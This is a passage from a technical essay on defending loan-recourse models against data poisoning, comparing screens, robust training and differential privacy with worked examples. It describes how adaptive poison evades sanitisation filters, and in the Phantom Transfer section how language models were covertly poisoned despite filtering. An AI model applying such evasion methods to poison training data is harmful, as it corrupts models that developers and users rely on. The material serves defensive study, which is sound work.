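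Distance screens use each record's label. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies screens that compute the centre of each class and remove records too far from the centre of their own class. The screen can measure that distance directly or along the line joining the two centres.

A neighbour screen flags a record if most of the records closest to it have a different label. The lender can then delete the record or give it the majority label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the relabelling version as a defence against flipped labels.

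Other screens need a fitted model. The lender trains once on all the records, then looks for those with unusually high loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses gradients instead. A record's gradient gives the direction and strength with which that record pulls on the model's parameters. SEVER computes every record's gradient at the fitted model, subtracts the average, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the records that pull hardest along that direction, refits the model, and repeats. The idea is that a group of poisoned records must pull in a common direction to shift the model.

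Influence screens flag a training record as suspect if they estimate that removing it would lower the model's loss on a set of trusted validation records. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Meta-Sift* that most poisoning defences assume such a set is available, even though all of a developer's sources may be untrusted.

The remaining approach is to screen each record by its provenance (where it came from, when it arrived and who has edited it since) rather than by its values.

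### The tests on poisoned recourse

Artelt and colleagues tested two methods, an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, to detect poisoned records. They calibrated both on the unpoisoned test set, ran them on the combined training data, and compared them with a baseline that flags records at random at the true poisoning rate. Precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) was "often not too bad", but both detectors had lower recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged) than random flagging.

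Flagging records at random at the true poisoning rate gives an average recall equal to that rate. If a tenth of the records are poisoned, a detector that does worse than random therefore misses more than 90% of the poison. At the 70% end of Artelt and colleagues' range, random flagging would catch 70% of the poison, so doing worse than random is much weaker evidence against a detector.

Random flagging is also a slightly odd baseline, because it may flag far more records than the detector. Suppose 100 of 1,100 records are poisoned, and a cautious detector flags ten records, five of them poisoned. Its precision is 50% and its recall is 5%. Random flagging at the true rate picks about 100 records and gets about nine right, so its precision and recall are both about 9%. The detector has lower recall, but its precision is more than five times as high. A fair comparison would have both flag the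 same number of records, and the detector would then have higher recall whenever its precision exceeded the poisoned share of the data. Part of the poor recall may therefore come from strict thresholds rather than a complete lack of signal. A lender repeating the test should measure recall at many thresholds, although in a real attack it won't know the true poisoning rate and so can't use that rate to choose a threshold.

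The journal version tests data sanitisation methods in addition to the outlier detectors. Artelt and colleagues conclude that existing defence methods "fail to detect those poisonous samples". They also ran an ablation on the attack's weighted sampling, which favours targets close to the boundary, and included that variation in their defence experiments. Their conclusion applies to the methods they tested, against an attack that was not designed to evade any particular detector.

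The conditions also favored the defender in one respect, because the detectors had clean data for calibration, which a lender under attack may not have.

### Ordinary features, wrong label

The attack places its records where counterfactuals lead, close to real applicants and at or just past the decision boundary. In credit data the boundary usually runs through a well-populated region, since many borrowers are neither clearly safe nor clearly risky. A poisoned record there has many neighbours, so its local density is unremarkable and an isolation forest needs about as many cuts to separate it as it does for any other record. Only the record's label is suspicious, and the density detectors don't use labels.

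A record's loss is a weak signal of poisoning. A logistic model gives a record exactly on its boundary a 50% chance of either outcome, so the record's loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whether its label is true or false. Poison planted further into the approved region has a higher loss, but so does the record of every honest borrower who looked safe and then defaulted. The lender also computes the loss with a model trained on the poison. If the poison has moved the boundary past the poisoned records, their loss is lower than it would be under the clean model.

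Comparing each record's label with those of its neighbours should work better, at least against isolated poisoned records, because a default planted past the boundary will mostly have repaid loans around it. This inference rests on the attack's geometry, not on Artelt and colleagues' tests.

Eight past borrowers are each described only by the total of their income and savings scores. Borrowers with totals of 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 defaulted, and those with 6, 6.5, 7 and 8 repaid. As in the earlier example, the threshold is halfway between the highest total among defaulters and the lowest among repayers, which gives 5. The screen flags any record whose label differs from the labels of at least two of its three nearest neighbours, and it flags nothing in this clean data.

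| Attack | Threshold, no screen | Threshold, flagged records deleted | Threshold, flagged records relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Add one default at 5.5 | 5.75 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Mark the repaid loan at 6 as defaulted | 6.25 | 5.25 | 5 |
| Add three defaults, at 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.05 | 6.25 |

Deleting the single planted default restores the clean threshold. Relabelling it as repaid leaves a false record in the data and makes the lender slightly too lenient. When the attacker has changed a true label, relabelling is the better repair, because deletion removes a good borrower whom the lender needs to locate the boundary. A lender should therefore know whether the attacker can add records or change labels before choosing between deletion and relabelling.

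In the last row, screening increases the attack's effect. Each of the three planted defaults has the other two among its nearest neighbours, so all three pass. The genuine repaid loan at 6 now has the defaults at 5.6 and 5.5 among its three nearest neighbours, so the screen flags it. Deleting it raises the threshold from 5.8 to 6.05. An applicant with a total of 4 would need to raise it by 1 under the clean model, 1.8 under the poisoned model and 2.05 after screening.

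*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes the same weakness in general terms, noting that poison points placed close together can easily defeat screens that filter out points whose labels differ from their neighbours'. Artelt and colleagues' attack may incidentally produce some clustering, since it adds several records per draw. The amount would depend on the number of targets and how widely the counterfactuals spread.

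SEVER might do better against a global attack than against an attack on one person. In a global attack, all the poisoned records pull the boundary the same way, whereas the handful of records used against one person may not change the direction in which thousands of gradients vary most. These are guesses, but a lender could easily check them in its own exposure test.

### What a leaky screen leaves behind

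Suppose a lender has 1,000 clean records and 100 poisoned ones, and a detector with 30% recall and 50% precision. Artelt and colleagues' detectors did worse than random, so they could not have reached that recall at this share of poison. The detector removes 30 poisoned records and 30 clean ones, leaving 70 poisoned records among 1,040. The poisoned share therefore falls from 9.1% to 6.7%.

This would be modest progress if the 30 honest records came from all over the table. But a screen that looks for suspicious labels deletes honest records mostly near the boundary, where they look most like poisoned ones. Suppose all 100 poisoned records lie in a narrow strip just above the clean boundary, along with 60 honest borrowers who repaid. Defaults make up 62.5% of the strip. After the screen deletes 30 records of each kind, 70 defaults and 30 repaid loans remain, so the default share rises to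 70%. A flexible model that follows the local majority is now more likely to refuse people in the strip than it was before the screen, even though the table as a whole is cleaner.

Deleting records lowers the poison's share of a region only if the precision of the deletions there is higher than that share. A detector's precision of 50% is far above the poison's 9.1% share of the whole table but below its 62.5% share of the strip, and the strip determines the advice.

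Deleting honest records can move the boundary even without an attacker. Suppose 40 past borrowers had totals between 5 and 5.5, and 12 of them defaulted, a rate of 30%. A lender that accepts a default risk of up to 20% should refuse people in that range. If a screen mistakes six of the defaults for poison and deletes them, six remain among 34 borrowers, or 17.6%, and the lender starts approving people in the range. The advice to applicants below the range then asks for a smaller change, because the lender has deleted evidence of the risk.

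For these reasons, precision and recall aren't enough to judge a detector. The lender should run the screen on data it trusts, refit the model, and measure how far the threshold and the cost of recourse move in either direction, then repeat the test with planted poison. In the three-default example, flagging one record would seem reassuring, and only refitting would show that the screen had made matters worse.

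### Scoring records by their effect on recourse

An influence screen based on accuracy can miss this attack for a different reason. In the eight-borrower example, suppose the trusted validation records have totals of 4 or less, or 6 or more, with the same pattern of defaults. Any threshold between 4 and 6 classifies them all correctly, so the attacker can move the model's threshold from 5 to 5.8 without changing validation accuracy. No poisoned record then has any influence on that score. The validation loss may still change, because it also depends on the model's confidence, but scoring records by their influence on the cost of recourse is more direct.

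Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, did this by adapting Data-SHAP, a method for valuing training records. Data-SHAP imagines adding the records one at a time, in random order, and credits each record with the change it causes:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of records that come before record $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the quantity of interest. In the original method, $V$ is usually accuracy. Artelt and Hammer replaced accuracy with the average cost of recourse.

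Averaging over orders matters when poisoned records have a combined effect. In the example with three planted defaults, removing only the default at 5.6 lowers the threshold by just 0.05, and removing only one of the others doesn't change it. Removing the honest loan at 6 moves it by 0.25. A screen that drops one record at a time would therefore rate the honest loan as more influential than any poisoned record. If the honest records are treated as always present, each default comes first in some of the orders, so Data-SHAP gives all three a share of the effect. Their scores are about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.31, which add up to the full rise of 0.8.

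Artelt and Hammer train a neural network and update it on one record at a time, because refitting a model for every order would take too long on real data. After each update they re-estimate the cost of recourse and credit the change to that record, then average the credits over many passes and restarts. Generating counterfactuals after every update would also be too slow, so they approximate the cost by the gap between the network's raw scores for the two classes.

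The method was tested on the Diabetes and German Credit data with three counterfactual generators. Between 1% and 30% of the records were removed, starting with the most influential, and the network was retrained five times for each measurement. In almost all cases the average cost of recourse fell significantly. Removing records at random, or removing those ranked highest by the accuracy-based Data-SHAP, often raised the cost. Removing the most influential records also reduced predictive performance, though less than removing those chosen by Data-SHAP. An off-the-shelf data valuation tool will therefore tend to rank the wrong records highest for this problem.

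They also looked for records that widen the gap between men and women in the German Credit data, measured by each group's worst-case cost. With the nearest-sample generator, the gap averaged 5.77 across the five splits of the data but was 13.06 in the worst. On that split, removing the records their method picked reduced the gap about as well as Data-SHAP or better, and preserved much more of the model's performance. Artelt (2024), in *Who Dunit?*, a talk on this work, lists poisoning among the problems that tracing explanations to training records could reveal, and stresses that the group results are sensitive to the split. A lender that ran the group screen on a single split could easily flag records because of chance differences in that split.

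Neither experiment contained planted poison, which limits what a defender can learn from them. The cost of recourse fell because the method deleted ordinary records that happened to raise it. Many of those could be genuine defaults near the decision boundary, which a lender needs to keep. Artelt and Hammer propose inspecting the listed records manually before possibly deleting any, which is the right way to use such a list.

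The score has two problems that need attention before anyone uses it against poison. First, the gap between raw scores measures the network's confidence as well as distance from the boundary. Doubling both raw scores for every applicant doubles the gap but leaves the boundary where it was, so a record can look harmful just because it makes the network more confident. Second, the average covers whoever the current network refuses, so newly refused applicants can pull it down, as in the earlier two-applicant example. Running the real generator on the top few hundred suspects would help with the first problem. Scoring the same applicants throughout, and counting anyone approved as zero, would fix the second. Artelt and Hammer leave open how to find groups of records that are influential together.

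Newer work on images does test detection on deliberately poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (Li et al., 2026) transforms the data and looks for training records whose influence scores then drop sharply, which it calls influence collapse. In tests against five other detection algorithms, on three attacks and three data sets, removing the records it identified undid the attacks best in every setting. This is encouraging for influence methods in general. But it isn't obvious what transformation would serve the same purpose for income and a savings score, and whether the results carry over to recourse needs to be tested.

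### Attackers who design around the screen

None of the poison discussed so far was designed to evade the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the data will be screened and designs the poison to pass. Years of research on poisoning attacks against predictions have shown that this makes a large difference.

Steinhardt and colleagues compared two versions of the distance screen. The oracle version computed its class centres from clean data, while the other computed them from the poisoned data it was screening. They tested both on MNIST-1-7, a set of images of handwritten ones and sevens, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. None of the attacks they tried against the oracle version pushed the test error above 4%, and they derived an approximate upper bound of 7% for any attack. An attack on the other version raised the error to 40%.

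The difference arises because poison moves the centres. Suppose 100 honest defaulters have an average total of 3, and the screen removes any default more than 3 away from the average, so nothing above 6 survives. If the attacker adds 30 defaults at exactly 6, the average rises to about 3.7, and defaults up to 6.7 now pass. An attacker who wants to make recourse harder may not need to shift the average, because the useful places for poison are around 5 to 5.5, well inside the original limit.

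In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five kinds of screen: the two distance screens, a loss screen, one that removes records far from their nearest neighbours, and one that removes records that fit poorly with the main patterns of variation in the data. They placed poisoned points close together and searched for the most harmful ones that would still pass. With 3% poison, they raised the error of a spam filter trained on Enron's emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier for film reviews from 12% to 29%. The screens had stopped earlier attacks that did not try to evade them. Error on MNIST-1-7 barely rose, so the vulnerability also depends on the data.

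These are old results about prediction error, and raising the cost of recourse is arguably easier because the attacker doesn't need to make the model wrong about many people. An attacker who can run a copy of the screen could also easily adapt Artelt and colleagues' attack by generating extra records and discarding those the screen flags. If the screen catches 30% of candidates, about 143 candidates yield 100 that pass, and the screen's recall on the submitted poison is zero. The surviving records might each do less damage, which the lender's exposure test should measure.

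Keeping the screen secret would help a little, but a lender shouldn't rely on that for long. Training data, software libraries and default thresholds are often public, and an attacker who can submit records repeatedly may learn about the screen from what changes.

### How far Phantom Transfer carries over

A recent experiment with language models shows that data screening can fail. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a language model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a large set of everyday prompts concisely. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, but other models fine-tuned on them started naming the target as their favourite.

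Eleven data-level defences failed to stop the attack reliably, even though some had unrealistic advantages, including a full description of it. None of the main filters flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. After an isolation forest had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target in 32% to 76% of its answers, depending on the target, compared with 36% to 78% after a tenth of the samples had been removed at random. One classifier, trained on actual examples of the poison, stopped the attack for one of the four targets. The word-frequency and language-model filters caught every sample of a cruder attack that relied on an odd trigger word.

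This result may not carry over to a lender, because by default every sample in these data sets was poisoned. A filter that removed a few per cent left a data set that was still entirely poison. Most of a lender's records are honest, so removing a poisoned one reduces the attacker's share. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's strength depended on the percentage of poison, so partial removal ought to help more when most of the data are clean. Their attack also succeeded with half the data clean, in a version where a password triggers the behaviour, but a lender would expect a much smaller share of poison.

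Poison is also harder to hide in loan records than in free text. Text can carry many faint cues in wording and emphasis, but a loan record with seven numbers and a label leaves little room for them. To make recourse require larger changes by shifting the boundary, an attacker must insert records with unfavourable labels where they affect the boundary, so a defender knows roughly where to look. Checking records one at a time has the same limit for both kinds of data. A default at a total of 5.5 is normal on its own, so such a check would miss the abnormal pattern of a hundred from one source in one month.

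*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many classical sanitisation tools work against a patch that an attacker reuses across images but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image. Recourse poison has no shared patch either, so a lender can't search for one.

### Looking at sources instead of records

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole data set and of the trained model. For a lender, provenance screening starts with storing the supplier, arrival date and edit history of every feature and label. The lender can then compare suppliers on similar borrowers. If four debt collectors report default rates of around 8% for totals between 5 and 5.5 and a fifth reports 60%, the lender has reason to contact the fifth, even though no single report looks wrong. The lender can also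 refit the model without each supplier in turn to see which removal moves the threshold most. This applies influence screening to whole suppliers instead of single records, so poisoned records from the same supplier can't mask one another.

The comparison has to control for differences between borrowers, because a collector who handles the hardest cases will honestly report more defaults. An attacker can also weaken the comparison by spreading the poisoned records thinly across many suppliers, though that requires corrupting more people.

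Random audits can find false records that don't look suspicious. The lender draws records at random and checks them against something the attacker doesn't control, such as bank statements or a call to the borrower. If 100 of 1,100 records are false and the checks are reliable, an audit of 50 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% of records are false, 50 checks have only about a 5% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks. An audit that finds a false record alerts the lender to the attack and provides a lead to follow, but it doesn't remove the other false records.

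Audits and edit histories will not expose borrowers whom an attacker recruits to take out loans and default, because the records accurately describe the borrowers, their loans and their defaults. The lender might still find these borrowers through shared addresses, a common referrer or a burst of similar applications. It then has to decide whether to leave genuine defaults out of its training data. Fraud investigators should make that decision rather than an automatic filter, because the same pattern could appear after an employer in one town lays off its staff.

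## Training the model so that a few records have little influence

Because screening misses some poison, a lender can also train the model so that no small group of records moves the decision boundary far. Most experiments on such methods have measured their effect on predictions rather than on recourse, meaning the changes that would get a rejected applicant approved. Some of the methods make those changes more demanding even when nobody is attacking, and this added burden matters as much as the protection.

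### Limiting the pull of each record

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. For records $z_i$, weights $w$ and a loss $\ell$, a common version is

$$\min_w \sum_i \ell(w; z_i) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss is convex and no record's gradient is longer than $G$. Then $k$ inserted records can shift the weights by at most $kG/\rho$. At the clean solution the pulls of the honest records and the penalty cancel out, which leaves only the poison's pull of at most $kG$. The resistance grows by at least $\rho$ for each unit that the weights move. Relabelling $k$ records can shift the weights twice as far, because each change removes one pull and adds another.

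In logistic regression on records scaled to a length of at most 1, $G$ is at most 1. With $\rho = 100$, 20 inserted defaults can therefore shift the weights by at most 0.2. A shift of that size hardly moves the boundary if the weights are around 10, but can move it substantially if they are around 0.5. Stronger regularisation shrinks the weights as well as the possible shift, so it doesn't always make the boundary harder to move.

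Shrinking the weights can also move the boundary on clean data. Suppose a lender's score is $b + w(T - 5)$, where $T$ is the total of an applicant's income and savings scores, and the lender approves anyone whose score is at least 0. Most software penalises $w$ but not $b$, which mainly reflects how common defaults are. If defaults are in the majority and $b = -0.4$, reducing $w$ from 1 to 0.2 raises the approval threshold from 5.4 to 7. An applicant with a total of 4 then needs 3 more points instead of 1.4, even without an attack. If repaid loans are in the majority, as in most loan books, shrinking $w$ lowers the threshold and makes the lender too lenient.

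The strength of the penalty therefore needs careful tuning. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) let an attacker who knew the whole system choose the most damaging records, while the defender kept adjusting the penalty to minimise the loss on a small trusted data set. They tested logistic regression and neural networks on image data. A fixed penalty reduced accuracy on clean data if it was too strong and left the model vulnerable to attack if it was too weak. The adjusted penalty avoided both problems and grew stronger as the attacker added more poisoned records. They also cite earlier results by Koh and colleagues that stronger regularisation sometimes made outlier detectors less effective, so a lender should test its outlier detector and its penalty together.

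A lender can also change the loss function. Under squared error, a record's influence on training grows without limit as the model's prediction gets further from the record's label. The logistic loss caps that influence for feature values of a given size. A bounded loss gives almost no influence to records that the model gets badly wrong, and a trimmed loss leaves out a fixed number of the worst-fitting records at each training step.

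A high loss doesn't identify this poison any better during training than it did during screening. If the score is $T - 5$, a planted default at a total of 5.5 has a logistic loss of about 0.97, while an honest borrower who defaulted with a total of 8 has a loss of about 3.05. Trimming therefore removes the honest default first. Capping the loss at 2 also eliminates the honest default's influence but leaves the planted one's unchanged. Trimmed and capped losses should work better against crude label changes deep in the approved region than against Artelt and colleagues' attack.

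### Splitting the records among several models

An ensemble trains several models on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Suppose a lender splits its records into five parts, and the five resulting models have thresholds of 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. An applicant needs three votes, so the ensemble's threshold is the middle one, 5. If poison reaches only the first two models and raises both thresholds to 9, the middle threshold becomes 5.2. Averaging the five thresholds instead would give about 6.7.

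Voting works only while the poison stays in a minority of the models. An attacker who inserts 100 records will usually reach all five parts, with about 20 records in each. Each part also holds a fifth of the honest records, so its poisoned share is about the same as in the full dataset. Voting can therefore do little when 10% of the records are poisoned and spread evenly across the parts. With many small parts, though, it can resist a few poisoned records and even support a certificate.

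Bagging, the most common way to build an ensemble, draws each model's records at random with replacement. If each sample is as large as the original table, each record appears in about 63% of the samples, which is enough to sway the vote. Random forests usually work this way, which may help explain why they did so badly against a single mislabelled copy in Alparslan's experiments. Bagging confines a poisoned record to a few models only if the samples are much smaller than the table.

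Random assignment also makes no use of evidence about which records are suspicious. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) uses three indicators to give each record a risk value: how close the record is to the boundary of a simple linear model, how far it is from neighbours of its own class and of the other class, and how far it is from the centre of each class. The method deletes no records. One version spreads the risky records evenly across the models, and the other, called Sink, sends those with the highest risk value to a single model. All the models then vote on the prediction.

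Bena and colleagues tested attacks that relabelled 2% to 11% of the training records, all from one class. One attack chose the records nearest the boundary, which is fairly similar to poisoning recourse by relabelling repaid loans. They measured recall, the share of that class that the model still recognises. For a lender, this would be the share of good borrowers who get approved.

Their two data sets gave opposite results. On Spambase, which had 3,626 emails after balancing, recall averaged 0.804 for a single undefended model and reached 0.845 for an idealised Sink ensemble, built using the exact list of poisoned records. On Musk2, with 2,034 molecule records, the same idealised ensemble scored 0.722, below the undefended model's 0.793. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the data set and to poison concentrated in a few regions. Setting the poisoned records apart left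 most of the models with little data in those regions.

They therefore tested the realistic version only on Spambase. The best variant, which counts how many indicators flag a record and uses Sink, improved recall by 0.02 on average over the undefended model. Assigning records by a hash, which is effectively random, improved it by 0.014. The difference is about three of the roughly 450 spam emails in the test set. With at most 5% poison, the risk-based ensembles were on average slightly worse than no defence. The test conditions also favoured these ensembles, because Bena and colleagues set the indicators' cut-offs separately for each attack and the attacker did not know about the defence.

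Sink routing is closer to deletion than it looks, because the model that receives the risky records has only one vote. Suppose 40 borrowers with totals between 5 and 5.5 have a high default rate, and the indicators flag all of them for being near the boundary. With nine models, eight would be trained without those records, so their boundaries would depend on borrowers further away. A variant that sent every record flagged by at least one indicator to a single model reduced recall by 0.468. A lender that tries this method should first check where the other models' thresholds fall on clean data.

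### What private training guarantees

Differential privacy takes a different approach and adds random noise to training, so that changing one record barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model. Formally, training is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of models,

$$P(M_D \in S) \le e^{\epsilon} \, P(M_{D'} \in S)$$

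where $M_D$ is the model trained on $D$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger protection. Its purpose is to hide whether a given person's record was in the data, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits what an attacker can achieve by changing $k$ records.

Their theorem covers any quantity that depends only on the trained model and never changes sign, so it can be applied to the cost of recourse. Fix a group of applicants and let $c(M)$ be their average cost under model $M$, counting anyone the model approves as zero. One changed record multiplies the probability that $c$ exceeds any level $a$ by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, and $k$ changed records multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral of these probabilities, so

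$$\mathbb{E}[c(M_{\text{poisoned}})] = \int_0^\infty P(c(M_{\text{poisoned}}) > a)\,da \;\le\; e^{k\epsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[c(M_{\text{clean}})]$$

The same bound applies to one person, a subgroup or everyone, wherever the attacker puts the poisoned records. The table shows the largest factor by which these records could multiply the expected cost.

| Changed records | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 1$ |
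|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | about $10^{43}$ |

At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee is useful against 10 poisoned records but not against 100. To keep 10 records from raising the average cost of recourse by 50% or more, a lender would need an $\epsilon$ of about 0.04. This average is taken over the random noise in training, so a single run can be worse. The increase is measured relative to the *private* model without an attack, whose recourse may already cost more than that of an ordinary model.

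The bound holds only if the generator uses nothing but the trained model and the applicant's features. Nearest-sample search and FACE also read the training records, so the guarantee does not cover them. In the earlier four-record example, deleting one repaid loan raised the cost of nearest-sample advice from 2 to 3, a 50% increase even if the model does not change. The limit in the table for one record at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 11%. Prototype-guided search and any distance measure that takes its scale from the poisoned data have the same problem.

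Much private training software offers only an approximate guarantee, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the definition. Within that probability the cost could be anything, so Ma and colleagues need a maximum cost $\bar{C}$. If $\mu$ is the expected cost on clean data, their bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c(M_{\text{poisoned}})] \le e^{k\epsilon}(\mu + s) - s, \qquad s = \frac{\bar{C}\,\delta}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}$$

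A lender could set the maximum cost at 10, for example, and assign it to anyone without a route to approval. With $\mu = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the extra term is tiny, and the bound for 10 records is still about 2.7. At 24 records, however, the bound exceeds 10, so the maximum is a tighter limit than the privacy bound.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the finished weights and one that adds a random term to the training objective. On 317 artificial points with $\epsilon = 0.1$, poisoning ten records had little effect, but the attack improved as the number grew from 20 to 100. On data about 1,598 red wines with $\epsilon = 1$, changing 100 records (6.3%) pushed a poor wine's predicted quality towards the attacker's target. The attacks always did less damage than the theorem allows, so either the bound is pessimistic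 or better attacks exist.

Noise strong enough to limit the effect of poisoned records can make the model much less accurate. In *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023) trained private logistic regression on 5,000 home equity credit records and generated recourse from it. Test accuracy fell from 85% without privacy to 56% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 53% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Even at $\epsilon = 1$, changing a single record could multiply the expected cost by 2.7.

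At roughly the same accuracy, more data lets a lender tolerate more poisoned records but not a larger share of them. For a given level of regularisation per record, the noise in the weights is roughly proportional to $1/(n\epsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of records. A lender with 100 times as many records can therefore use an $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller and tolerate 100 times as many poisoned records. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the tolerated share was one record in 5,000, or 0.02%, and the accuracy was already unacceptable. The smallest share of poison that Artelt and colleagues tested was 5%.

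Huang and colleagues prefer to train the model normally and add noise to each applicant's predicted probability before computing the advice. This is meant to hide who was in the training data and does little against poison. The calculation still uses the ordinary trained weights, so if poison has moved them, the advice is based on the wrong boundary, with noise added.

### When robust training raises the cost itself

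"Robust" often means that small changes to a person's features don't change the model's decision. Robustness to poisoned data means instead that small changes to the *training records* don't change the model. A model can have one property without the other. A lender that ignores its training records and always sets the threshold at 5 is immune to poisoning, but a tiny change in total still flips the decision for an applicant at 4.99. In the four-record example, no past borrower's total is within 1 of the threshold, so small changes to their totals don't change their decisions, but relabelling one loan moves the threshold from 5 to 6.5.

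Adversarial training is meant to make a model robust to altered inputs. Each step looks for the change within a set radius that most increases a record's loss, then trains the model to classify the altered record correctly. This conflicts with recourse almost by definition, because recourse is a change to the inputs that flips the decision. If no refusal flips when every feature changes by at most 0.3, a refused applicant must change at least one feature by more than 0.3 to be approved.

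In *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) measured the effect using German Credit, the Adult census data (48,842 people) and the COMPAS data on 18,876 defendants released on bail. They trained logistic regression and neural networks with radii from 0 to 0.3 and ran four types of generator, including a search like that of Wachter and colleagues. The cost of recourse was always higher for the adversarially trained models and tended to rise with the radius. Validity fell, reaching an average of zero for radii above 0.2.

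The main objection to making a model robust to protect recourse is that the lender would make recourse harder for every applicant, whether or not there is an attack, to prevent an attacker from doing the same.

Krishna and colleagues measured validity by giving each search limited resources and counting how often it found a counterfactual that the model accepted. A validity of zero therefore means that every search failed within those limits, and a longer search might have found a high-cost counterfactual. This may make little difference to the applicant, since a lender can only pass on advice its generator finds. Krishna and colleagues plot the cost increases without stating percentages. Their theorems limit the size of the difference in cost but don't prove its direction, so the evidence that costs rise is experimental.

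Some of the increase may come from how generators use scores. An appendix to the study's 2023 preprint shows that adversarial training of a linear model subtracts the radius times the sum of the absolute weights from every record's margin, which acts as a penalty on large weights. Suppose a lender gives an applicant with total $T$ a score of $w(T - 5)$, and its generator aims for a score of 1 instead of stopping at the boundary. With $w = 2$, an applicant with a total of 4 needs to reach 5.5, an increase of 1.5. With $w = 0.5$, the same applicant needs to reach 7, an increase of 3, even though the boundary is still at 5. Ordinary regularisation can have the same effect. A lender should compare the change needed to reach the boundary as well as the change it advises, because lowering the generator's target is much easier than retraining the model.

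Adversarial training could also increase the effect of some poisoned records. Without it, a flexible model might reject only applicants very close to a single planted default, but adversarial training trains the model to reject everyone within the chosen radius of that record. Bena and colleagues describe a version by Geiping and others that is adapted to poisoning. It adds correctly labelled poisoned records during training to protect neural networks against targeted attacks, but it too concerns predictions rather than explanations.

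### Training on counterfactuals

Like adversarial training, training on counterfactuals can make a model robust to altered inputs. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates the counterfactuals while the model is learning. In each round, the method picks some training records and searches for changes that would move each one into another class. It compares the finished counterfactuals with real records from that class and penalises the model for scoring the counterfactuals as more typical of the class than the real records. It also uses the unfinished counterfactuals from early in the search, which differ only slightly from the original records, as altered inputs that the model must still assign to the original class.

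The method is meant to stop small but unrealistic changes from crossing the decision boundary while still letting realistic ones cross it. It can also make the model rely less on features that people can't change, such as age, by leaving them out of the comparison.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training of the same neural network on nine data sets. The table shows results for the four that contain real tabular data. Implausibility is the average distance between a counterfactual and real records of the wanted class. The cost and validity figures are for counterfactuals that were not allowed to change age.

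| Data set | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Validity, ordinary training | Validity, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | no clear change | no clear change | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

They also altered the test inputs by up to 0.1 per feature, using two standard attacks. The ordinary networks' accuracy dropped almost to zero in some cases, while the networks trained on counterfactuals kept much more of theirs. Training on counterfactuals mostly left accuracy on unaltered data unchanged, with a substantial drop only on Give Me Some Credit.

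These results show that a model can resist altered inputs and still offer lower-cost recourse on some data, but they don't refute Krishna and colleagues. Validity fell in both studies on Adult, the data set they share. On the credit card data, the search found no valid counterfactual for about a quarter of cases, and the 18% rise in cost covers only the rest. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches can raise validity and acknowledge that more plausible counterfactuals generally have higher costs. The cost reductions in the table also depend on protecting age, but a lender might let its generator change other features that are just as hard for applicants to change.

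Neither study trained on poisoned data, so the better accuracy on altered inputs is no evidence of protection against poisoning. Counterfactual training might strengthen an attack, because it treats the stored records of each class as the standard for what is realistic. Planted defaults near the boundary would teach the model that such people typically default, and the unfinished counterfactuals around them would teach it to refuse similar applicants too. A lender could test this by training the network with and without counterfactual training on the same poisoned records and comparing the cost of recourse for the same applicants, first with a single planted default and then with a large batch.

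## Choosing a counterfactual generator that withstands a moved boundary

The defences described so far change the training data or the model. A lender can instead change the counterfactual generator so that its advice still works if the decision boundary moves. One approach recommends changes that make applicants resemble typical approved borrowers. Another looks for changes that would get an applicant approved under every model close to the current one. Researchers have tested both mainly by retraining models on unpoisoned data, so most results concern ordinary updates rather than attacks.

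### Advice that leads towards typical approved borrowers

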